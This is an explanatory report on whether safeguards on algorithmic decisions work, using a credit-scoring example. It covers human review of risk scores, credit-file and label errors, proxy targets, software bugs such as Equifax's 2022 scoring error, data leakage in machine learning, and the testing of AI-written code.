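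Studies of child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, support this. The workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. As Lee and colleagues recount, one study found that they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Another found that the gap between the rates at which they selected Black and White children for investigation was 9%, but would have been 20% if they had followed the algorithm alone. These workers had case details and professional experience, which the participants in the parole study lacked.

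### Green's case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that they assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, which the evidence contradicts. For example, judges can already override risk scores, but researchers have found that they often do so in ways that increase detention and racial disparities. Explanations haven't reliably helped, and sometimes lead people to trust wrong advice more.

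Green also argues that oversight rules can make matters worse by making a bad system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when sentencing if they kept their discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. Green replies that a court with doubts about a tool's accuracy should examine the tool. He says that if a system needs frequent overrides to be safe, its owner should improve it or stop using it.

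Oversight also lets a vendor advertise its algorithm as more objective than people, then blame the human reviewer when something goes wrong. A caseworker who reviews the decisions didn't choose the model's features, its threshold or her own workload. Green gives the example of Austria's public employment service, which praised its algorithm's precision but described it as only a "second opinion" when the public objected.

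Green wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable, with evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using it. He doesn't conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone.

The studies from Allegheny County show that his pessimism about reviewers doesn't hold everywhere, and he acknowledges that staff there overrode many errors. But this doesn't undermine his proposal. If some reviewers halve a disparity and others add to it, an organisation should find out which kind it has before it cites human oversight as a safeguard.

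### Conditions that an organisation can measure

Defenders of oversight can reply that it works under certain conditions, and that an organisation can check whether its own process meets them. Guidance from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly counts oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* calls for continuous assessment of whether human control works. Four conditions are fairly easy to measure, but the evidence for them is uneven.

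| Condition | What the lender would measure | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Known errors in the queue | How many planted errors reviewers catch | Laboratory studies often include deliberately wrong advice, as Daish and colleagues did. The field studies above relied on errors or disagreements that already existed. |
| A judgement before the score appears | How often the score changes the reviewer's mind, and in which direction | The hiring and lending, admissions and parole experiments did not test this. |
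| Enough time per case | Whether the catch rate falls when reviewers work faster | Laboratory experiments link time pressure to reliance on advice. The admissions experiment did not vary the time. |
| Rates of override | How often, and for whom, reviewers disagree with the model | Many studies measure this, but the rate alone doesn't show who was right. |

Planting errors is the most direct test. Our lender could add 50 invented applicants to a month's refusals, each with an error a careful reader could find, such as a missed payment dated before the applicant opened the account. If caseworkers catch 15, their catch rate is 30%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%. The lender should also plant sound refusals to measure how many the caseworkers wrongly reverse. The main weakness is that the test covers only the kinds of error somebody thought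 to plant. Reviewers may also look harder if they know they are being tested.

Having the caseworker record her own judgement before she sees the score would show whether she is contributing anything. If she would have approved an applicant from the file but refuses after seeing a score of 330, the score probably changed her mind. The lender could then count how often such changes turn a right decision into a wrong one. However, she would have to assess every case properly, which would lose much of the time the model saves.

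The lender can calculate the time available for each review before it hires anyone. A caseworker with 1,000 refusals to review in a 150-hour month has nine minutes for each, including any telephone calls. If checking a disputed debt takes half an hour, she can't do it often, even if her instructions require it.

Override rates are most useful when the lender compares them across groups of applicants and tracks the outcomes. If caseworkers reverse 12% of refusals for men and 6% for women with similar files, they may be adding a bias that the model doesn't have. Some official guidance treats very high agreement between reviewers and the model as a sign that a decision is in effect automated. This warning is reasonable, but a target for overrides would encourage the random reversals in the first example.

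Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) reports that warnings made people less likely to adopt a model's bias. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, however, a warning wasn't enough to stop people from following the generic model as often as the fair one. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases.

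One round of testing won't be enough, because reviewers' behaviour changes as they get used to a model. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance took this into account. They propose giving some reviewers the model throughout, some not at all, and starting or stopping it for others at different times. A lender could then compare a caseworker's decisions in her first and tenth weeks of using the model, and find out whether she still decides well when it is unavailable.

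Most of this research still takes place outside ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes the field as divided between conceptual frameworks and checking tasks that are mostly artificial, with little evidence about what reviewers do on the job. A lender would therefore learn more about its caseworkers from its own tests than from any of the published averages.

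The results also need to reach someone who can change the model. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for oversight published in 2026, gives the example of a hiring system that transcribes some applicants' speech less accurately than others'. An interviewer can ignore the system's rating of one applicant, while a separate team watches for patterns and can switch the rating off for everyone. In our example, the caseworker's review reduced the wrong refusals from 200 to 140. If the lender could reduce them to 120 by improving its formula and data, it would have fewer wrong refusals without a review than it now has with one, and it wouldn't make the 40 unsound loans.

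## Measurements of data errors and what they do to decisions

A caseworker who reads only a credit report can't tell that one of its entries belongs to someone else, so a lender also has to look for errors in the data. A person's record can contain a wrong value. The training data can contain wrong labels, which misstate what past borrowers did. A model can also be trained to predict a poor target, an outcome that is easy to record but differs from what the organisation cares about.

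A wrong value in a person's record mainly affects that person. Wrong labels and a poor target distort the model, so they can affect every applicant, including those whose records are correct.

### Wrong values in credit files

If our applicant's missed payment belongs to someone else, her true score is 390 and the refusal is wrong. This mistake lowers a score by 60 points, so it causes a wrong refusal only for people whose true score is at least 380 but below 440. Someone with a true score of 450 would drop to 390 and still get the loan. Errors can also help people. An applicant who should score 330 would get a loan if the credit agency had failed to record her missed payment.

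It is therefore worth counting separately how many people have errors in their files and how many of those errors matter. The most thorough measurement is an American study from 2012, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, summarises in its *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015). Researchers reviewed all three national credit reports with people invited from a large random sample. They drafted dispute letters about any error that could affect a credit score, waited at least eight weeks and obtained the reports again. FICO, the company behind the most common American scores, then recalculated the scores.

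| Result | People | Share of all 1,001 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged an error that could affect a score | 262 | 26% |
| Had a report changed after a dispute | 206 | 21% |
| Had a score change as a result | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier, which can mean cheaper credit | 52 | 5% |

NCLC (2026), an American consumer group, says the one in five people whose reports changed had a verified error, but a credit bureau can change an entry without establishing that it was wrong. The study could also have missed real errors, because the bureaus changed nothing for 56 people who complained. When researchers later interviewed 121 people with unresolved disputes, 37 had come to accept that the bureau was right.

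Only nine people's scores fell after a correction. People have little reason to report a mistake that helps them, so the study provides little evidence of how many borrowers get loans because debts are missing from their reports. The study also counted anyone with an error in at least one of three reports, so a lender that obtains only one report is less likely to see the error.

Our applicant's problem is a common complaint. People alleged that the debt belonged to someone else in more than 80% of the disputes about debt collection entries and about 35% of the disputes about ordinary accounts.

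Newer surveys give very different figures. In Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup* (2024), 44% of volunteers who managed to check their reports found an error, and 27% found one about debts. But in a nationally representative survey that Consumer Reports ran in October 2023, only 11% of people who had ever checked their report had spotted an error. People who suspect a problem are probably more likely to volunteer, and Consumer Reports (2024) acknowledges that its volunteers were not nationally representative. Both surveys relied on what people reported, so they can't show whether files have become more accurate since 2012.

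In Britain, the FCA's *Credit Information Market Study Interim Report* (2022) compared the files that the three large credit agencies held on about 48,000 people in 2019. If two agencies disagree about someone, at least one has a wrong or incomplete file. The largest differences were in income. When the FCA ranked people by income and divided them into ten equal groups, two of the agencies placed more than 54% of people at least two groups apart. In our formula, a £10,000 difference in recorded income is worth 40 points.

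The agencies usually agreed about court judgments for unpaid debts, but there were many exceptions, and these can decide whether an applicant gets credit. Of the lenders that the FCA asked, 45% automatically refused applicants for at least some products because of an unpaid judgment from the past year.

### Files that contain too little

An error-free file can still contain too little to predict much. The FCA calls a file "thin" if it has at most two accounts, all opened in the past six months. Among people known to all three agencies, 45% of those with only thin files lived in the most deprived areas of England, compared with 29% of those with fuller files at every agency.

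Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used data on 50 million consumers to measure how well an American credit score predicted risk for different groups. To include people whose mortgage applications had failed, they checked whether applicants later fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as car loans. On a standard measure of how well a score ranks people by risk, the score did 7% worse for ethnic minority applicants than for others, and 9% worse for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

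Training a separate model for each group hardly narrowed these gaps, and neither did giving the disadvantaged groups more weight in training. Differences in the files, such as having few accounts or a short history, explained about half of the gap.

Blattner and Nelson also estimated that random error in the score was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. Suppose that, in our example, the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points for people with full files and 44 for people with thin ones. An applicant who would score 400 if the lender had complete information has a 16% chance of falling below 380 and being wrongly refused with a full file, and a 32% chance with a thin one. The error also helps some people, since an applicant who should score 360 has the same chances of getting a loan by mistake.

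According to their model of the mortgage market, making the scores equally precise would cut the gaps in approval rates by up to half. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions, since nobody has equalised the scores' precision and observed the result.

*Credit Scores* (2024) seems more optimistic about modelling. It finds that conventional American scores misclassify people with low scores more often, and presents a model that does significantly better, including for marginalised borrowers. The two findings are compatible because a better model can improve predictions for everyone and still leave a gap between groups. A lender would probably need more information about people with little credit history, such as whether they pay rent on time, to close that gap.

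### Wrong labels in the training data

In our lender's training data, each past borrower has a label showing whether they missed a payment within a year. Suppose that 10% of borrowers who pay by bank transfer really miss one, and that the lender's system wrongly marks 5% of the other 90% as having missed a payment because transfers sometimes arrive a day late. The recorded rate is then 10% + (5% × 90%) = 14.5%. A model that uses payment method as a feature will treat these borrowers as riskier than they are, and a new applicant with a perfect record will lose points for paying by transfer.

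Some missed payments also never reach the credit agencies. Blattner and Nelson point out that some lenders don't report to the agencies, and that disadvantaged borrowers may use those lenders more.

The best-known measurement of label errors is *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), by Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller. It examined ten datasets of images, text and audio that researchers widely use to test models. A program flagged items where a trained model confidently predicted a different label, and people then checked them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in a dataset were wrong, and at least 6% were wrong in the test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Larger models tended to reproduce more of the mistakes, so the errors could make a worse model score higher than a better one.

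These datasets don't involve decisions about people, and the method might not work on our lender's records. The false records of missed payments look just like real ones, so a model's predictions would be no more likely to conflict with those labels than with correct ones.

Property taxation is a closer comparison. American counties tax homes on their estimated value, and some estimate it with models trained on past sale prices, so an incorrectly recorded price gives the model a wrong label to learn from. *Hidden Errors in Big Data* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) compared data from two large suppliers, ATTOM and Cotality, with official records for Cook County, Illinois. About 1.5% of the matched prices were wrong by more than 5%, and the average error was hundreds of thousands of dollars.

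Many of the wrong prices were exactly two thirds of the real price. One supplier confirmed that when it has no price for a sale, it may calculate one from the tax on the sale. Suppose the tax is 0.75% of the price and the buyer pays two thirds of that tax, which is $1,500 on a $300,000 home. A supplier that mistakes the $1,500 for the whole tax divides it by 0.75% and records a price of $200,000.

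A price of $200,000 looks normal, so a search for extreme values won't find it. Comparing the two suppliers wouldn't help much either, because about three quarters of their wrong prices were wrong in both sets of data, and in 99.8% of those cases both had the same wrong figure.

Between 12% and 15% of the county's sales had no match in the suppliers' data, mostly because the sale was missing or misclassified. These gaps did more than the wrong prices to distort estimates of how much the county overtaxes cheaper homes. The study didn't establish how many homeowners received a wrong tax bill.

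### A target that stands in badly for the real aim

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. At the hospital studied, patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for consideration.

The model did not use race as a feature. It predicted the cost of a patient's care over the coming year about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

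The reason is that illness leads to spending only if a person gets treatment. Black patients had worse access to care, and cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill White patients. The model correctly predicted that they would cost less, and the hospital treated this as a sign that they needed less help. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would have raised the share of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

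The researchers then trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the model's manufacturer, using records of about 3.7 million patients across the country. A target that combined health with cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same score by 84%.

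Cost was a poor target for this programme, which was meant for patients with the greatest health needs, although an insurer that wanted only to forecast its spending could defend using it. The new target isn't perfect either, because someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions.

Every bill in the hospital's data could have been correct, so checking patients' records for mistakes would not have revealed the problem. Our lender's target could have a similar fault, because it counts a borrower as a success even if she makes her loan payments by falling behind on her rent.

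### Why held-out data can miss these faults

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, records set aside before training. This shows whether the model has learned a general pattern or only memorised its examples. But the held-out records normally come from the same source as the training data and have the same faults.

Let $y$ be what a borrower really did, $\tilde{y}$ what the lender recorded and $\hat{y}$ what the model predicts. A test on held-out borrowers measures $P(\hat{y} = \tilde{y})$, but the lender wants to know $P(\hat{y} = y)$. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 held-out borrowers have wrong labels. A model that correctly predicted what every borrower did would score 95%. A model that had also learned the pattern behind the recording errors could score 100% despite being wrong about those 50 people, and a developer who relied on the test would choose it over the more accurate model.

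The health model would have passed a test of this kind, because its developers would have compared predicted costs with actual costs. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results. Smith and colleagues also needed a separate source, so they checked a sample of disputed prices against the original deeds.

### What data quality checks catch

ISO/IEC 5259, a series of international standards on data quality for machine learning, includes measures of accuracy, completeness and how well the data represents the relevant population. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets similar requirements for high-risk systems, though the EU has postponed them. To meet such requirements, our lender would carry out the checks below.

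| Check | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source and date of each field | A missed payment dated before the account opened | A recent entry from a reliable source that is wrong |
| Plausible range | Credit use of 5,000% | One missed payment too many |
| Missing values | A supplier that has stopped sending incomes | A debt that no lender reported |
| Comparison with original records | Typing errors and wrong labels | A real debt filed under the wrong person |
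| Coverage of groups | Too few self-employed borrowers in the training data | Wrong entries about well-represented groups |
| Drift over time | A sudden jump in missed payments after a supplier changes its system | An error that has been there from the start |
| Correction by the people concerned | A stranger's missed payment | Errors that help the applicant, and wrong labels for other borrowers |

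None of these checks tests the target. To test it, the lender has to compare its scores with a separate measure of what it wants to achieve, such as whether borrowers report hardship.

Comparing a sample of files with the original records is good for estimating an error rate, but it corrects few files. If 1.5% of 10,000 files are wrong and the lender checks 300, it will probably find four or five of them. About 145 wrong files will remain among the rest unless the lender finds and fixes the cause.

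Agreement between sources is good evidence of accuracy only if they obtained the information separately. The FCA assumed that a file was more likely to be accurate if all three agencies agreed. This is reasonable for entries that one agency might lose or misfile, but one lender's mistake can appear in all three agencies' files, because between 86% and 92% of the accounts in them came from lenders that report to all three.

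Staff may also overlook conflicts between documents. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026) tested whether people who review loan applications noticed signs of tampering. Reviewers raised a justified concern in 9 of 23 judgements when an account number was inconsistent within a single file, but in 5 of 78 when the only inconsistency was between files. Software can compare account numbers much more reliably than these reviewers did.

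### Errors that the affected person has to find

When a person's file lists a real debt that belongs to someone else, the entry can pass almost every check, because it has a source and a plausible value and matches the original lender's books. The mistake is in the link between the debt and the person, and often only that person knows that she never borrowed the money.

ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, describes the case of Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado. Her credit score fell by about 85 points because of a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. She sent the credit bureaus documents showing this, and the loan's account manager confirmed that she wasn't responsible. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers. She sued them in January 2026.

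When a consumer disputes an entry, according to Consumer Reports, the credit bureau forwards the dispute through an automated system to the company that supplied the entry, and some of these companies rely on their own data. If the company has linked a debt to the wrong person, checking the entry against the records it came from can't correct the error. American law requires bureaus to follow "reasonable procedures" to ensure accuracy. In 2023 an appeals court held that a consumer can sue over inaccurate information that is easy to verify objectively, even if the bureau accurately repeated what a finance company had told it.

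The letter in the running example lets our applicant check the entries about herself, but she cannot tell from her own file that the lender mislabelled thousands of past borrowers.

### Whether organisations carry out the checks

A lender could notice many missing or conflicting entries by consulting a second credit agency. According to the FCA's interim report, lenders used only one of the three large agencies for 91% of applications between mid-2017 and mid-2019. Some lenders may have checked in other ways, such as asking the applicant. In the property market, suppliers generally keep their methods confidential, so outsiders can't tell what checks they perform.

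There is more evidence about how American credit bureaus handle disputes, and much of it is discouraging. ProPublica reports that TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes about 38 million entries in 2021. Examining every entry by hand would have meant nearly 900 per worker per working day. TransUnion says it has since hired more staff.

ProPublica also analysed complaints made through the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. Experian resolved nearly 20% of them in the customer's favour in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025. Both companies say that many complaints are illegitimate, and the CFPB partly agrees. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that complaints of all kinds rose from 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025, which the agency blames on credit repair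 firms and social media influencers.

A large increase in baseless complaints would reduce the share that deserve a correction. But Equifax, the third large bureau, did not show a similar decline. It had agreed to reform its dispute process under a CFPB order in January 2025, while the agency later cut back its enforcement against other companies. This suggests that regulatory pressure also affects how many errors the bureaus correct, though the data doesn't show how many of the rejected complaints were justified.

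A small number of disputes isn't good evidence that the data is accurate, because people give up. In the FTC's follow-up interviews, 84 people still believed their report contained an error that the bureau had refused to correct, and half of them planned to drop the matter.

In Britain, the FCA's *Credit Information Market Study Final Report* (2023) proposed a common format for credit data, a simpler way to dispute errors, and rules on how lenders correct them. *CP26/7* (February 2026) followed with detailed proposals, including a duty on lenders to share data with designated agencies. The consultation closed on 1 May, and the FCA is considering the responses.

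## Coding standards and software checks, and what they catch

A lender with accurate files and a sound formula can still make wrong decisions if there are errors in the software that fetches the data, applies the formula and acts on the result. Arkansas's care algorithm contained such errors, and a simpler error could affect our lender.

### How a missing value approves the wrong applicant

Suppose a credit agency sometimes sends a report without a count of missed payments. The lender's database accepts only whole numbers in that field, so the programmer who built it stores −1 to mean "unknown". Another programmer writes the scoring code without knowing this, and the code treats −1 as an ordinary number. Our applicant has one missed payment and should score 330. If her count is missing, the software calculates

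300 + (4 × 35) − (60 × −1) − 50 = 300 + 140 + 60 − 50 = 450

Subtracting 60 times −1 adds 60 points, so the lender approves her. The bug gives someone with $n$ missed payments an extra $60(n+1)$ points, which helps people with the worst records most. Because the error favours applicants, the lender might not notice it until some of them fall behind on their payments.

A few lines of code would stop this. They are in Python, a common programming language:

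```python
import pytest

def score(income, missed, credit_use):
    if missed < 0:
        raise ValueError("Missed payments unknown: refer to staff")
    return 300 + 4 * income - 60 * missed - credit_use

def test_known_applicant():
    assert score(35, 1, 50) == 330

def test_unknown_count():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        score(35, -1, 50)
```

The line beginning `if missed < 0` is a range check. It runs on every application and stops the calculation if the count is impossible. The two functions at the bottom are unit tests, which run one small piece of the program on chosen inputs and compare the result with the right answer. `test_known_applicant` passes with or without the bug, because it never uses −1. `test_unknown_count` fails if the range check is missing, so a developer who ran it before release would find the problem.

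These checks miss some faults. If the first programmer had stored unknown counts as 0, our applicant would score 390, and no range check would flag a count of 0. The unit tests also wouldn't catch a program that passes credit use to this function as 0.5 instead of 50, because that fault is in a different part of the software. To catch it, the lender needs an end-to-end test, which starts with a raw application and credit report and checks that the final score is 330.

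### A coding error at Equifax

According to the consent order from CFPB (2025), the credit bureau Equifax changed the code on a scoring server on 17 March 2022. Some models then calculated time-based features, such as whether someone had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, from a fixed date instead of the current one. The error lasted until 8 April. Equifax concluded that it had scored more than 600,000 people at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Lenders may have offered thousands of people worse terms as a result.

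The CFPB found that Equifax had put "test code" into a live system. The $15 million penalty also covers the company's handling of disputes (CFPB, *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*). Equifax consented to the CFPB's order without admitting wrongdoing, according to the law firm Orrick (2025).

Equifax measured the damage with what it called a score shift analysis. If it had scored a sample of files with the old and new code before the release and compared the results, it would probably have found the fault. A unit test with two different dates could also have exposed it.

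That March, another coding error duplicated disputed debt collection entries in 46,400 people's files. Equifax corrected the code in April but didn't finish removing the duplicates until at least November. A lender that fixes the −1 bug would likewise have to find the loans it had already approved by mistake.

### What coding standards require

Coding standards are rules for writing, checking and changing software. *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025) sets out how the UK government should assure its analysis, including machine learning models. *Quality assurance of code for analysis and research* (Office for National Statistics), known as the Duck Book, is its companion for people who write code. Neither binds a private lender, but a lender could adopt the practices they describe.

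| Practice | Fault it targets | In the credit example |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Two people make different assumptions | The document defines −1 as "unknown" and sends those cases to staff |
| Version control (a dated record of every change to the code) | Nobody knows what changed or how to undo it | The lender can find the change that caused the bug |
| Review by a second person | Authors overlook their own mistakes | A reviewer who knows the database asks what happens to −1 |
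| Automated tests | A later change breaks something that worked | A test fails if somebody deletes the range check |
| Separate training and test data | The model looks more accurate than it is | The lender tests the formula on borrowers it did not learn from |
| Reproducible build | The same code gives different results on another computer | The lender fixes the version of every software library it uses |
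| Log of each decision | The organisation can't find the people affected | The lender can search for every approval with a count of −1 |
| Controlled changes | Unfinished code reaches real applicants | New code goes live only after it passes the tests and someone approves it |

The Government Analysis Function requires a model to be formally checked by someone other than the person who built it, even for quick or simple work. Apart from this rule, the effort should depend on the risk, and *Code quality assurance checklists* offers three levels to choose from. One of the checklists, *Higher quality assurance*, asks teams to run their tests after every significant change and to add a test whenever they fix a bug, so that the bug can't come back unnoticed.

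That checklist also includes recording the software's configuration whenever it runs. A lender should also log the inputs, the score and the model version for each decision. If it discovers the −1 bug after six months and 60,000 decisions, it can then use the log to find the 300 applications with a count of −1 and score them again. Without the log, it would have to request credit reports again, and those may have changed.

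The guidance gives no figures for how many faults each practice prevents. The Government Analysis Function describes an error in the Department for Education's school funding allocations for 2024–25 that the department's quality assurance missed. It also describes training sessions at the energy department in which staff examine a sabotaged model. Our lender could do something similar by planting the −1 bug in a copy of its code and counting how many reviewers find it.

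### Test information that leaks into training

Keeping training and test data apart is hard. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a false relationship between the features and the target that comes from how the data were collected, sampled or prepared. Leakage usually makes a model perform better in tests than in use, because new cases don't contain the same relationship.

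Leakage can happen in several ways. A borrower with two loans might appear in both the training and the test data, which gives the model part of the answer before the test. The lender might train on loans from 2025 and test on loans from 2024, which gives the model information from after the test period. Or the model might use a feature that the lender could not have had when it made the decision, such as how many reminder letters it later sent. In testing, that feature would identify almost everyone who fell behind, but new applicants haven't received any reminders yet, so the model would rate them all as safe.

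Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026), in *PaMIR*, a collection of 19 public credit datasets, measured how much this last kind of leakage can inflate a model's score. (The team works for zypl.ai and declares a conflict of interest.) Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than one who didn't, so guessing scores 50%. On loans from the lending platform Bondora, a model that used only information available at the time of the decision scored 76.8%, while a model that used 30 columns recorded afterwards scored 100%.

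A common safeguard is to drop any single column that predicts the outcome suspiciously well. On the Bondora data, this rule caught only one of the 31 columns recorded too late, because the others were weak predictors alone and revealed the outcome only in combination. In a set of American small business loans, the length of the loan in months revealed the outcome. Where it was a multiple of 12, 3.6% of borrowers had defaulted, compared with 87.7% of the rest. This is probably because the data shows the full term for loans that reached it and a shorter one for loans that failed. Liashkov and colleagues therefore ask whether the lender could have known each column's value when scoring the application. No program can answer that without information about how the lender collects its data.

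### How common leakage is, and how much it matters

Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 reviews, covering 17 fields, that together identified errors of this kind in 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. In law, one review found problems in 156 of the 171 papers it examined. These totals probably undercount the affected papers in those fields, since most reviewers read the papers without inspecting the code. They don't give a rate for all of science, because the list includes only reviews that found errors.

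More recent reviews suggest that the problem continues. *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (2025) examined 101 papers on recognising emotions from a standard dataset, and found at least one of four methodological errors in 88 of them. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 95.5% in 14 studies with more leakage and 80.2% in five with less. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the studies' patients and methods.

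Controlled experiments isolate the effect of one mistake by running the same model with and without it. Sharma (2026) made 600 such comparisons on eight datasets in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, and Roth (2026) used 2,047 datasets in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*

| Mistake | Average inflation of AUC, in percentage points | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the luckiest of ten random starting points | 4.5 | Roth |
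| Choosing between models by their test results | 4.0 | Roth |
| Replacing categories with average outcomes that include test cases | 2.4 | Sharma |
| Choosing features with the help of test cases | 1.9 | Sharma |
| Copying a fifth of the test cases into the training data | 1.5 | Sharma |
| Rescaling features using all the data | about 0 | Sharma; Roth |

Rescaling the data before splitting it made almost no difference in either study, although textbooks commonly warn against it. The mistakes that made a large difference gave the model, or the person choosing it, access to the test answers. Suppose our lender replaces each applicant's employer with the share of that employer's staff who missed a payment. If only two borrowers in the data work for a firm and one is a test case, half of that number comes from the answer the model is supposed to predict. In Sharma's experiment, this mistake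 added 5.9 points when each category had about two members, but 0.6 when each had fifty.

The benefit of a lucky starting point disappeared by 5,000 records, but half of Roth's datasets had fewer than about 1,900. A lender with 50,000 past borrowers should therefore worry less about luck than about columns recorded after the outcome, because adding more borrowers doesn't fix those. It should also test on its most recent loans, because Roth found that randomly mixing old and new records hid a further 2.3 points of inflation, on average, in datasets that changed over time.

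### What code review finds

The best evidence for inspecting code comes from political science. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars whose complete code and data were public. They found leakage in four, all from leading journals. These were the only papers of the 12 to claim that complex models beat logistic regression, a much older method based on a weighted sum. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three papers and fell from 14 points of AUC to one in the fourth. According to Princeton University's page on the project, nobody could have caught these errors just by reading the papers.

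A manager who sees only a summary of test results when deciding whether to approve a model is in much the same position as those journals' reviewers. Leakage can also exaggerate how much an opaque model adds, which matters to a lender deciding whether it needs one. In Sharma's experiment, duplicated records inflated the results of random forests, which combine many decision trees, by 2.6 points, but those of logistic regression by only 0.7.

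Kapoor and Narayanan propose a 21-question form to make leakage easier to find. Researchers must use it to argue that they kept the test data separate, that each feature is legitimate, and that the test cases represent the population they care about. The form would have revealed the leakage in all four papers, but researchers can fill it in incorrectly, and readers need the code to check the answers.

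Software can detect some data leaks. Roth cites a program that tracks training and test data through a developer's code and is right in 93% of its warnings, but that figure doesn't measure how many leaks it misses. *LeakageDetector* (2025) describes a free tool that points out leaks and suggests corrections. Its evaluation covered people's experience of using the tool after an hour's tutorial, but didn't separately measure its accuracy.

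Liashkov and colleagues run eight automatic checks on their credit data and also test the checks. They deliberately recreate the leak each check is meant to find and confirm that the check flags it. They also run each check on harmless data to confirm that it flags nothing. Our lender should test its range check the same way, because a check that has never stopped anything may be broken.

### Code that AI writes

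AI models now routinely write, review and test software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) summarises several earlier measurements of the faults in their code. In one study, about 40% of the programs GitHub Copilot wrote had exploitable security flaws, though the tasks were chosen because such flaws are common in them. In a set of about 331,000 programs from nine models, at least 62% were vulnerable. Developers have since replaced these models with much stronger ones, and a security flaw is a different problem from a wrong credit score. A lender therefore can't use these figures to estimate how often a current model would get its scoring code wrong.

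AI is also good at finding flaws. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted flaws and repaired 68% of those they found. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had known about.

Ghanem's main concern is that an AI that writes code and an AI that tests it may have the same blind spots. Let $b(x)$ be the chance that the writer makes a mistake in task $x$, and $t(x)$ the chance that the tester would miss it. The share of tasks in which a mistake gets through is

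$$P_{\text{escape}} = \mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[t] + \mathrm{Cov}(b,t)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks, and the covariance is positive if the two tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose the writer makes a mistake in 10% of tasks and the tester misses 20% of mistakes. If the two are unrelated, mistakes get through in 2% of tasks. But suppose that a fifth of the tasks are hard for both, so that the writer's rate is 30% and the tester's is 60%, while on the rest the rates are 5% and 10%. The averages are still 10% and 20%, but now mistakes get through in 4% of tasks.

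Programs written by people can also share failures. In a classic experiment that Ghanem describes, 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Two studies from 2026 repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and also found many shared failures. Ghanem makes the broader claim that AI systems that write, defend and attack software all fail together, but this is still a hypothesis.

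A lender can measure the overlap on its own software by planting faults that the AI writer didn't make, then comparing how often the AI tester misses those with how often it misses the writer's own. In the example above, the tester misses 20% of planted faults but 40% of the writer's, which shows that the two share blind spots. A different kind of check, such as a range check or a reviewer who knows the database, may then catch more of the missed faults than another AI tester would.

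Even a perfect tester can't correct a faulty specification. If the specification says only that the number of missed payments is a whole number, an AI can write code that follows it exactly and treats −1 like any other whole number. Another AI can then confirm that the code meets the specification. Somebody who knows that the database uses −1 to record a missing count has to put that in the specification.

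### Testing a model that has no full specification

Tests compare software with its specification, but the formula's weights came from data, so the lender has no specification against which to test the 60. It can still write down some of the behaviour it expects and test for that:

- A higher income, with everything else unchanged, never lowers the score.
- A different name or reference number never changes the score.
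- The other applicants in the same batch never affect the score.

To test the income rule, the lender could take 1,000 past applicants, raise each one's income in ten steps, and check all 10,000 new scores. Our formula doesn't need this test because the weight on income is a positive 4, so the rule holds for everyone. With a complex model, the test could miss a dip in the score between two steps. Developers can prevent such dips with training methods that don't allow the score to fall as income rises.

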